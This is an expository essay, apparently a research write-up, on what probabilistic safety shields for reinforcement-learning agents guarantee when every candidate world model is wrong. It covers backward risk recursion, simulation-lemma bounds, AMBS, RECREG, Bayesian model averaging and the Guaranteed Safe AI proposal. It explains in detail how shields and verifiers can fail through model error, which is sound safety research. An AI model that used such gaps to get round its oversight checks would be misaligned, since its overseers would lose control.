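# What safety shields guarantee when every candidate world model is wrong

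## Shields, world models and what it means for every model to be wrong

A safety shield checks the actions proposed by an autonomous agent, such as a robot, a drone or a piece of control software. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to an outcome the designers have forbidden. If the estimate is over a set limit, the shield blocks the action or substitutes another. Engineers first used shields with conventional reactive software. From about 2018, researchers applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such an agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it, which can do far more harm in traffic than in a computer game.

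The risk estimate comes from a world model, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. With a correct model, a shield can come with a mathematical proof about the behaviour of an agent that nobody fully understands. But correct models are hard to obtain. An engineer may have two or three useful but false models of a loading ramp, and no way to write down the true one. Statisticians call this situation M-open, and it is far from obvious what a shield can guarantee in it.

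### The model behind the shield

Most shields use a Markov decision process as their world model. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

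*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey for Communications of the ACM, illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and the wind pushes it diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p.

The designer then marks some states as unsafe and chooses a horizon, the number of future steps the shield checks. A probabilistic shield nearly always needs a finite horizon. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, an event with a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen if the agent runs forever, so a shield with an infinite horizon would forbid almost everything. Mission time and battery life are natural choices for the horizon.

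### Computing the lowest achievable risk

The shield needs to know, for each state, how small the probability of an unsafe event can be if the agent behaves as carefully as possible from there on. Write V(s, h) for that lowest probability from state s with h steps left. For an unsafe state V is 1. For any other state V is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise

V(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1),

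where the sum runs over the next states s′. The calculation goes backwards, from zero steps left to one, then two, and so on up to the horizon. The quantity inside the minimum is the risk of taking action a in state s and being careful afterwards. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold.

An example with four states shows how it works. A robot starts in a hall, and its goal is to reach a dock. It can take a longer route with no risk or step onto a narrow ledge. On the ledge, it can creep or dash. Creeping takes it to the dock with probability 0.5, leaves it on the ledge with probability 0.48 and makes it fall with probability 0.02. Dashing takes it to the dock with probability 0.9 and makes it fall with probability 0.1. The dock is permanently safe, and the fallen state is permanently unsafe.

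| Steps left | Risk of creeping on the ledge | Risk of dashing on the ledge | Risk of stepping from hall to ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.02 = 0.0296 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.0296 ≈ 0.0342 | 0.10 | 0.0296 |

With a horizon of three steps and a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets the robot step onto the ledge and creep, but not dash. With a threshold of 0.02, it keeps the robot off the ledge. With a threshold of 0.03, it allows the step onto the ledge, which has a risk of 0.0296, but then permits no action there. The shield now calculates risk over a full three steps from the ledge, and even creeping has a risk of 0.0342. Pranger and Könighofer call a state with no permitted action dangerous, and their tool then falls back on the least risky action available.

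Shields come in two arrangements. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if necessary. Both use the same calculation, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

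### What the threshold limits

A shield with a threshold of 0.1 can leave the agent with more than a 10% chance of disaster, even when the model is perfect. Könighofer and colleagues give a chain of five states in which the agent moves forward four times. At each move it can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The designers want the total risk over the four moves to stay within 0.1. If the shield checks at each move only whether the agent could still keep the risk from then on within 0.1, it permits B every time, since the agent could take B now and A at every later move. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

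The shield guaranteed that a careful continuation always existed, but it did not make the agent follow one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this gap to the usual shield having no memory, which keeps it tractable but means it ignores the risk the agent has already run. A shield could track past risk and refuse a second B. Könighofer and colleagues decline to do this because such shields are hard to compute and restrict an agent for dangers it has already escaped. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead constructs history-dependent shields that do bound the total risk. The second position looks right for anyone who has to sign a safety claim, or at least the claim has to state which of the two quantities it concerns.

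Another common rule sets no fixed ceiling on risk. In the version that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out, an action passes if the probability of staying safe after it is at least a given fraction of the best probability achievable from that state. At least one action therefore always passes, but the same action, with the same risk, may fail in a state where much safer actions are available and pass in one where they are not.

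### A proof about the model

All these guarantees hold only within the model. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that if the model wrongly classifies a state as harmless, the shield does not protect against reaching it. In a summer-school lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) named an accurate world model as the method's central assumption.

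In the ledge example, suppose the true chance of slipping is 0.06 per creeping step instead of 0.02, and the chance of reaching the dock is lower by the same amount. The shield still computes a risk of 0.0296 for stepping onto the ledge and permits it under a threshold of 0.05, but the true risk is 0.06 + 0.48 × 0.06, or about 0.089. Over three steps on the ledge, creeping now carries a risk of about 0.103, while dashing still carries 0.10. Although its computation contains no errors, the shield therefore permits creeping and forbids dashing, which is now slightly safer.

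Model checking in the usual sense cannot detect an error in the world model, and neither can a demonstration in which the simulator and the model agree. In one experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies through a grid where the wind displaces it with probability 0.05, under shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Stricter thresholds led to fewer crashes in training, and the two shields that tolerated some risk helped the drone learn faster than it did with no shield. This is good evidence that shields work when the wind is as modelled, but it doesn't show how they perform when the wind is stronger.

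Errors also get in before anyone estimates a probability. Pranger and Könighofer recommend that the designer build the shield from an abstraction that keeps only the features relevant to safety, since the full model is usually too big. Könighofer and colleagues give temperature as a feature that a drone's shield can leave out, though it could matter if ice forms on the rotors. The designer must also supply a function that translates sensor readings into states of the abstract model, and a shield that receives the wrong state will look up the wrong risk. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) traces errors through six stages, from data and observations to feedback and updating, and warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety.

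Some designers replace each transition probability by a range and plan for the worst value in it. That moves the assumption to the range.

### Learning which model fits best

Suppose an engineer has two candidate models of the robot's slip rate on the ledge, 0.02 and 0.10, and wants to know which fits the data better. Before testing, she gives each a prior probability of one half. She then hangs a net under the ledge, makes the robot creep for twenty steps and sees it slip twice. The likelihood of a model is the probability of the observed data under that model. For this sequence it is 0.02² × 0.98¹⁸, about 0.00028, under the 2% model, and 0.10² × 0.90¹⁸, about 0.0015, under the 10% model. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.16 for the 2% model and 0.84 for the 10% model.

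The log score makes the same comparison one observation at a time. It is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, so higher is better. The 2% model scores about −0.02 for each step without a slip and −3.9 for each slip. The scores over a run of data add up to the log-likelihood, so if the priors are equal, the model with the highest total score has the highest posterior.

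The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average amount of log score that a model loses per observation compared with the true process:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p is the true distribution, q is the model's and x runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero when the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the true slip rate is 0.06, the divergence is about 0.027 for the 2% model and 0.010 for the 10% model. The difference looks trivial, but over ten thousand steps it adds up to about 165, and the posterior odds in favour of the 10% model come to something like e¹⁶⁵ to one. That is as near to certainty as anyone could wish, and the model is false.

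Bayes' rule is applied correctly in this example, but the assumption it rests on fails. That assumption is realizability, which means that the true process is among the candidates and has a positive prior probability. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) states the general result that when the true process is not among the candidates, Bayesian averaging converges to the single candidate closest to it in KL divergence.

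The model closest to the truth in KL divergence may overstate or understate the risk, and the difference matters a good deal for a shield. The 10% model overstates it, so the robot loses some time. If the true rate had been 4%, the same calculation would have favoured the 2% model, and the shield would have assumed half the real risk per step.

The engineer can estimate which of two models is closer to the true process p without knowing p, because p's own score cancels when she subtracts one divergence from the other. Estimating how far each model is from p is harder, because that calculation requires p itself. She may therefore be able to rank her wrong models without knowing whether the best one is accurate.

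### M-closed, M-complete, M-open

In 1994 the statisticians Bernardo and Smith sorted such problems by the relation between the true process and the list of candidate models, which they wrote as a script M:

- M-closed: the true process is on the list, though nobody knows which entry it is.
- M-complete: the true process is off the list, but the analyst can conceive of it.
- M-open: the true process is off the list and the analyst cannot write it down.

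A robot engineer can face all three kinds of problem. If a ramp has one of two known surface coatings and she has an exact model of each, her problem is M-closed. Suppose instead that she has a detailed simulation of rubber on wet steel that takes an hour per trip. It is too slow to run inside a shield, but she can use it overnight to grade her quick models, so the problem is M-complete. If the danger comes from spilled detergent, or from people who step onto the ramp for reasons of their own, the problem is M-open, because she has no such simulation and can grade her models only against a record of what has happened so far.

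Researchers agree on what M-closed means but disagree about the line between M-complete and M-open. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, note that the definitions are "not entirely agreed upon". *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* defines a problem as M-open if the analyst cannot specify the true model because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. By that definition, more resources could turn an M-open problem into an M-complete one. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, draw a sharper line, calling a problem M-open only if no true model can even be conceptualized, so that it is improper to assume one exists.

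*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) draws the line in yet another place. In both cases the analyst gives up the idea of a true model, and the cases differ in whether she builds a rich reference model to stand in for it. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) likewise bases the distinction on whether anyone has formulated an acceptable "belief model".

The practical reading is more useful for shields. A fall from a ramp has causes whether or not anyone can model them, but the engineer has nothing better to check her list of models against. The strict reading also makes theorems hard to prove. Zulj and colleagues study methods for analysts who lack the true model, but to prove anything about how those methods behave in the long run, they have to assume that a true process exists, which makes their setting M-complete. Most results labelled M-open probably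 rely on the same assumption. The M-open case is not unusual. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls the other two categories simplifications of reality, and *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) considers M-open the more realistic setting for economic modelling.

It is then unclear what the prior means. If the engineer knows that both her slip rates are false, she can hardly believe that one of them is true with probability one half. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* acknowledges this tension and assumes that users are comfortable with it. Le and Clarke suggest reading the number as a "pseudo-belief", the weight one would give the model as a predictor. Others replace posterior weights with stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict held-out data. On any of these readings, a weighted average of the models' risk figures is a forecast rather than the probability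 that the robot will fall, and someone has to check separately whether it underestimates the risk.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The question interests AI alignment researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against human interests, because one of the field's more ambitious proposals depends on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone will never justify high confidence in a powerful system, since testers can always miss something. It proposes that such systems carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. A shield has the same components on a small scale,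 with the list of unsafe states as the specification and the backward recursion as the verifier. If nobody can say what a shield guarantees when its model of a ramp is wrong, a meaningful certificate for a power grid or an economy is unlikely.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They answer that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would be a sign that accurate models are possible. The second answer seems weaker, because a model inside a neural network is no use to a verifier who cannot read it.

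Their main answer is that the model should include its own uncertainty. They note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. The formula also needs a value for ε, which the engineer doesn't have in an M-open problem.

The largest attempt to build the tools for such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded and directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that in November 2025 the agency cancelled the phase that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised machine learning, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably supply the same abilities. Dalrymple has since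 left, and the programme's revised thesis by his successor Ammann, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that phase to mathematical tools. The original plan was written in the hope of international agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as closed, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

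World-modelling is still mostly theory. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple said that there was nothing yet for an outsider to try and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027. The model he has in mind is a set of scientific premises from which a machine could prove, say, that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, rather than a simulation of the future. He argued that science already has roughly the right theories at the scale of infrastructure, though not all of them are in a form that a computer can use. In Bernardo and Smith's terms, he is betting that power grids and drug factories are M-complete, which may be a good bet for the physics. For the people involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 listing possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one, which is sound as long as the list is long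 enough. Ammann leaves more room for ignorance in a thesis that proposes a framework that can also represent uncertainty without assigning it a probability, and monitors that check at run time whether observations still fit the model.

### The wet ramp

A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. A delivery robot makes trips over a ramp, and before each trip it can see whether the ramp is wet. On 99% of trips the ramp is dry, and the robot never falls but is delayed with probability 0.5. On the other 1% the ramp is wet, and the robot falls with probability 0.5. The fall is the unsafe event, and a delay is only a nuisance. The engineer has two models. Both have the correct frequency of wet ramps, but each has either the delay probability or the fall probability wrong.

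| | Probability of delay, dry ramp | Probability of fall, wet ramp |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| True process, harder variant | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Model A is exactly right about nearly every trip but badly wrong about the trips on which the robot can fall. Model B is mediocre on ordinary days but right about the danger of a fall. With any threshold from 0.01 up to just under 0.5, a shield built on Model A sends the robot up the wet ramp, while a shield built on Model B keeps it at the bottom. In the harder variant, the true probability of a fall on the wet ramp is 0.7, and even Model B, the more pessimistic model, underestimates it. The engineer sees only the rows for the two models and the record of past trips.

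## Turning model error into a bound on reaching an unsafe state

The engineer with the wet ramp wants to promise her customer that the robot falls at most 1% of the time. Averaged over all trips, this is true even without a shield, because the ramp is wet on one trip in a hundred and the robot falls on half of those, or 0.5% of all trips. But the promise would mislead a customer who relies on it to send the robot out in the rain, where the risk of a fall is 50%.

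### The parts of a promise

A safety promise has to state which event it concerns, over what horizon, with what probability, averaged over what and on what assumptions. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit the event, the horizon and the probability into one formula:

P≥1−Δ ( □≤n Ψ ).

Ψ is a statement that is true in every safe state, such as "no collision, and stopped if the light is red". The box means "always", so the part in brackets means that Ψ stays true for the next n steps. The formula holds in a state if the probability of this is at least 1 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and n = 30, that means at least a 90% chance that the next 30 steps are safe.

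The formula applies to one state at a time, so it averages only over random outcomes from that state onward. Other guarantees average over more. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that keeps the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour within a budget. In its motivating example, the best policy meets a cost limit of 0.5 by tossing a coin between two actions, one of which a classic shield would block. A guarantee of this kind is sensible for a fleet's repair bill but poor for a fall that could injure somebody. The proven bound is also only as good as the agent's learned estimate of future cost.

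Nearly every guarantee for a shield with a learned model includes a similar condition on the model's accuracy, so it is useful to ask how accurate the model has to be.

### From one-step error to risk over many steps

The natural measure of error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. On the wet ramp, Model A puts the probability of a fall at 0.01 and the true probability is 0.5, so the distance is 0.49. Equivalently, the distance is e when the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, summed over all outcomes, comes to 1 − e. This sum is the overlap between the distributions.

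Suppose that a model's one-step predictions are within e of the truth everywhere the policy goes. Now imagine two robots that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the real environment and one in the model. Their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − e, so one can link the two random draws in such a way that both robots move to the same state with probability at least 1 − e. If they do, the argument repeats from there. After H steps the robots are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^H, and if they have stayed together throughout, either both have reached an unsafe state or neither has. Hence

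| true risk − modelled risk | ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H × e.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the simple bound on the right is 0.1 and the sharper one is 0.095. A model with an error of at most a tenth of a percentage point at every step can therefore understate the risk of reaching an unsafe state by nearly 10 percentage points. Dalrymple and colleagues use the quantity (1 − e)^H for guaranteed safe AI.

Reinforcement learning researchers call results like this simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the sharper form from the overlap argument and showed that it can't be improved. Their proof uses a pair of two-state processes. In shield terms, the model gives a state zero risk, but each step there actually carries a 0.001 chance of disaster. After 100 steps the modelled risk is 0 and the true risk is 9.5%, which exactly equals the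 sharper bound. The two forms differ much only over long runs. At 1,000 steps H × e reaches 1 and rules nothing out, while the sharper bound is 0.63. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) caps H × e at 1, which is good enough for most purposes.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that any improvement has to come from how people train the model, since better analysis cannot shrink the gap.

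The bound holds for any fixed policy, including the careful policy that a shield computes from its own model. A shield can therefore allow for model error by subtracting H × e from its threshold. If e is 0.0002 and the horizon is 100 steps, the margin is 0.02, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 should permit only actions with a modelled risk of at most 0.03. If e is 0.001, the margin is 0.1, which exceeds the threshold, so no action passes. The careful policy may also be worse than the one a perfect model would give, but by Lobel and Parr's argument the difference is at most twice the bound.

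Model error loosens the bound less for unsafe events than for total reward, because each run counts at most one unsafe event. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound for total reward in which the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, and mentions that some researchers therefore run their models forward for fewer than ten steps at a time.

### Approximate model-based shielding

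Goodall and Belardinelli designed approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) for agents that start with no model of their environment. DreamerV3, a neural-network system, learns a world model from the agent's experience. Before each action, the shield uses this model to simulate many futures in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its own policy. If enough of these futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid safety violations takes over.

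In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests on five Atari games, the target was a 90% chance of 30 safe steps. The shield allowed for an error of 0.09 in its estimate, so it passed an action only if at least 99% of 512 simulated futures were safe. The theorem behind this margin requires the model's one-step predictions in every state to be within 0.09/30, or 0.003, of the truth in total variation. They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter to safety.

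The paper reports scores and violations from the games, which cannot settle whether the model was as accurate as the theorem requires. The program also departs from the theorem in other ways. The simulated futures run for only 15 steps, since errors accumulate, and another learned component, a safety critic, estimates the cost of what comes later. Atari agents also see the screen rather than the full state of the game. For this case the paper proves that DreamerV3's training objective pushes down an upper bound on the relevant error, and it adopts DreamerV3 "in the hope that we may use the results". However, this proof does not establish how large the error still is after training.

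Over 10 million steps of training on *KungFuMaster*, the shield cut violations from 427,476 with unshielded DreamerV3 to 10,936 with AMBS. On the driving game *Enduro*, violations fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and a simpler agent with no world model or shield had 108,000. The *Enduro* figure for AMBS averages one violation every 76 steps, which seems high for a target of 30 safe steps nine times out of ten. It doesn't refute that target, because violations may come in bursts and the total includes the early period when the model had learned little. Each result also comes from a single training run. I think these results are decent evidence that looking ahead with a learned model reduces accidents, but almost no evidence about whether the shield meets its 90% target.

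### RECREG

The newer method in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) checks what happens when the backup policy, instead of the agent's own, takes over after the proposed action. The action passes if the backup policy could still avoid an unsafe state. The method also gives each step its own risk budget, and the budgets add up to the total risk that the designer accepts. This mostly solves the problem with a fixed threshold, under which an agent limited to a 10% risk at each move ran a 34% risk over four moves. The budgets cover only the actions that the shield lets through, so any risk that the backup policy runs before the first of these is additional.

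Smaller risk budgets require a much more accurate model. One version of RECREG learns its model by counting transitions, and the model's one-step error must be at most the step's budget divided by the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Suppose the designer accepts a total risk of 0.1 over 100 steps and divides it evenly. Each step then has a budget of 0.001, and with a look-ahead of 100 steps, the error must be at most 0.00001 for every state and action. The number of visits that the theorem requires to each state-action pair grows with the square of the ratio of look-ahead to budget. In this example, that is ten billion visits to each pair, before a further factor for the number of states.

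The counts are noisy, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that single estimates of each probability "compromise the shield's safety guarantees", so some shields use confidence intervals instead.

RECREG also assumes that if an action's risk over the unlimited future exceeds its budget, its risk within the look-ahead does too. This is fair for Goodall and Belardinelli's examples of a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and a submarine that will run out of oxygen. The assumption is harder to meet for a small, constant hazard. At one chance in a million per step, the risk takes about 51,000 steps to reach 5%, so the look-ahead would have to be that long.

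In environments small enough for the method to keep a table of every state, RECREG met its safety targets in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger of these environments. For the deep-learning version, the guarantees carry over only "under the assumption of a suitably accurate dynamics". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), by the same researchers, uses a model that comes with error bars. Its theorem assumes that these error bars are wide enough with high probability, which the engineer doesn't know when no candidate model is true.

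The proofs for AMBS and RECREG contain a mistake. Both compare distributions averaged over the time steps and conclude that the risk is off by at most half of H × e. In the two-state example, with e = 0.001 and 100 steps, that bound is 0.05, but the real gap is 0.095. An average over steps does not bound the risk because an unsafe event needs to happen only once, at any step. RECREG's exact check is still sound because it subtracts the full margin. Checks that rely on simulated futures need some of the margin for sampling error, so they require a one-step error half as large as stated, or 0.0015 in the Atari games.

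### An average hides the wet ramp

Designers seldom measure total variation. They usually train and compare models by log score, which is tied to KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts one measure into the other:

total variation ≤ √( KL / 2 ).

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) states the accuracy condition for AMBS in terms of KL divergence, which must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state to estimate the risk over n steps to within ε. By Pinsker's inequality, this keeps the total variation within ε/(2n), so this version has the correct factor of two. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the permitted divergence is 0.0000005.

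No such figure is available for the wet ramp, but the example's true process is known, so we can work out how well both models do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, average over trips | 0.016 | 0.086 |
| Total variation, average over trips | 0.0049 | 0.198 |
| Total variation, dry trips | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total variation, wet trips | 0.49 | 0 |
| Log score, average over trips | −0.709 | −0.779 |

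Model A is better by every average in the table. Its KL divergence of 0.016 implies, by Pinsker's inequality, an average total variation of at most 0.09, and the actual average is only 0.0049. But on wet trips, which are 1% of the total, the total variation is 0.49. A bound on the average can therefore hold even when the model is dangerously wrong in a rare situation.

Dividing the average divergence by the frequency of wet trips gives a bound for those trips, but it can be very weak. If the average divergence is 0.016 and 1% of trips are wet, the divergence on wet trips is at most 1.6. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in a probability to 0.90, which is little help because that error can never exceed 1. If the ramp were wet on one trip in a thousand, the same average would allow any error.

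In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) find the same difficulty in learned world models. When a model is trained on recorded experience, they write, "we can only be certain of its average accuracy". In their example, an agent rarely enters one region of its environment. That region has almost no effect on the training loss, so the model can be completely wrong there, and it predicts a reward of 20 where the true reward is negative. A policy optimised in the model goes straight to that region. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* likewise notes that optimisation can favour actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Planning with the model may therefore lead an agent into the rare situations where a low average error can hide a large one.

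Delgrange and colleagues also quote an earlier bound for individual states, which divides the average loss by how often the agent visits the state. In a continuous environment, the probability of visiting any exact state is typically zero, so the bound is undefined. Their remedy is to keep each new policy close to the one that collected the data, which limits how misleading an average can be. But this gives a guarantee about average returns, and a shield needs one for particular states, such as those on the wet ramp.

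Total variation can also be too strict. It gives Model B an error of 0.2 on dry trips, all of it about delays. If the engineer counts only two outcomes, a fall and no fall, Model B's error on a single trip is zero everywhere, while Model A's error on wet trips is still 0.49. Total variation also ignores the direction of an error. A model that gave a fall on the wet ramp a probability of 0.9 would be 0.4 away from the truth but safe to use, because it overestimates the risk. The bounds above are sufficient but not necessary, so a shield with a much worse model may still meet its guarantee.

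### A high score need not mean a small error

So far the arithmetic has used the true process. The engineer has only the log scores, preferably on held-out trips, meaning trips that she did not use to fit the models. In the long run, a model's average log score is

average log score = − (entropy of the truth) − (KL divergence of the model from the truth).

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. On the ramp it is 0.693 per trip, because a delay on a dry ramp and a fall on a wet one each have a probability of one half. Model A therefore scores −0.709 and Model B scores −0.779. As with the slip rates on the ledge, the engineer can rank the two models, because the entropy cancels when she subtracts one score from the other, leaving 0.070. But the bound requires Model A's own divergence, 0.016, which she can't calculate from its score without knowing the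 entropy.

On dry trips, Model A gives a delay a probability of 0.5, so it scores −0.693 on every trip, whether or not there is a delay. If delays on these trips are like fair coin tosses, the model is perfect. But if a loading-gate timetable unknown to the engineer determines every delay, the entropy is zero and Model A scores 0.693 per trip lower than the truth would. If half the trips meet a closed gate, the two cases can produce the same trip records and the same scores.

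Comparing more models can only raise the lower bound on a model's divergence. If she finds a third model that scores −0.700, she learns that Model A's divergence is at least 0.009. The guarantee needs an upper bound on the error, and failing to find a better model doesn't provide one. In an M-complete problem, she could use her slow, detailed simulation as the reference and calculate its entropy, but in an M-open problem she has no such reference.

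The engineer could instead ignore both models, record what happens on wet trips and estimate the probability of a fall directly. With enough wet trips, her estimate would converge to 0.5, even if neither model were correct. The counting version of RECREG gets its guarantee this way, and the method works if the recorded state contains everything that affects the risk. Suppose the state records only that the ramp is wet, but the risk is 0.4 when it is wet with rain and 0.9 when it is wet with detergent, as it is on one wet trip in five. The estimate still converges to 0.5, because counting now averages over the two risks within a single state. That figure is right for wet trips as a whole, but too high for rain and too low for detergent.

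### A hundred trips

A small error per step can lead to a large error over a longer run. With no shield, Model A, the better-scoring model, predicts a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of a fall per trip, which gives 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, over 100 trips. The true chance is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per trip, which gives 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, over 100 trips.

The worst-case bound is no help here, because 100 times the error on wet trips is 49. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves a more useful, averaged form, which adds up the one-step errors along the states that the policy actually visits in the real environment. For the ramp, 100 times the average error of 0.0049 is 0.49, which is above the real gap of 0.38. An average error can therefore support a guarantee about the whole run, provided that the average is over the trips the robot will really make. Pinsker's figure of 0.09 is too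 loose even for this, because 100 times 0.09 is 9.

The proviso about the trips is easy to break. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma with two terms, one for the model's error on the data it learned from and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A change in the weather can do as much harm as a change of policy. Suppose the customer moves the robot to a site where the ramp is wet on 10% of trips, and the engineer corrects that frequency in Model A but changes nothing else. The average error rises tenfold, to 0.049 per trip. Over 100 trips, the model now predicts a 10% chance of a fall, but the true chance is over 99%.

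## Weighting the models by posterior probability

An engineer who fully trusts neither of her models can use both and set their weights from the data. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) takes each model's posterior probability as its weight:

P(fall | data) = Σ P(fall | M_k, data) · P(M_k | data),

where the sum runs over the models M_k. If a model has unknown parameters, its own forecast is already an average over their possible values, so BMA averages twice. On the ledge, where two slips in twenty steps left the 2% model with a weight of 0.16 and the 10% model with 0.84, the averaged slip rate is about 0.087.

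### With the true process on the list

Suppose that half of all ledges have a slip rate of 2% and the other half 10%. Then 0.087 is the correct probability, because over many ledges with the same record, the robot would slip on 8.7% of its next steps. A shield could safely compare that figure with its threshold. As the record for a ledge grows, the posterior probability of the true model tends to 1, and the average approaches that ledge's true slip rate. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* states that BMA's forecasts are also optimal by log score.

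Even when every model is false, BMA's total log score cannot fall far below that of the best model. With two models and equal priors, BMA gives any record at least half the probability that the better model gives it, because that model makes up half of the initial average. BMA's total log score is therefore never more than ln 2, or 0.69, below the better model's, however long the record. With K models and equal priors, the limit is ln K, which is a strong guarantee if only the log score matters.

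### How averaging becomes selection

As in the ledge example, the lead in total log score determines the posterior odds. After n independent observations, the odds in favour of model A over model B are on the order of e^(n(D_B − D_A)), where D is a model's KL divergence from the true process. Unless the two divergences are equal, the average therefore puts nearly all its weight on the model with the smaller divergence as n grows. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* compares eight normal distributions, and Bayesian model averaging (BMA) also ends up selecting just one of them.

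When the weights concentrate on one model, they are good evidence that it is the nearest to the truth. Rossell (2018) proved in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression* that the probability of selecting any other model is at most twice the expected posterior weight of the other models.

A robot's observations are rarely independent, since each state depends on the one before. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (Mildner, 2026) extends the theory to dependent data, very large sets of hypotheses and sets that contain no single best one. The posterior still concentrates on hypotheses whose long-run score is close to the best available, provided that the prior and the convergence of the scores meet certain conditions. Mildner also gives a counterexample to a 2009 theorem by Shalizi on how fast this happens,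 so convergence rates taken from Shalizi's paper need checking.

### Two hundred trips on the ramp

On the wet ramp, Model A is nearer to the truth by about 0.070 per trip. Suppose the engineer puts a crash mat beside the ramp, switches the shield off and records 200 trips. On average, the record would contain 198 dry trips, half of them delayed, and two wet trips, one of which ends in a fall.

| Kind of trip | Number | Model A's lead in log score, per trip | Total |
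|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, delayed | 99 | +0.511 | +50.57 |
| Dry, not delayed | 99 | −0.336 | −33.31 |
| Wet, no fall | 1 | +0.683 | +0.68 |
| Wet, fall | 1 | −3.912 | −3.91 |
| All trips | 200 | | +14.03 |

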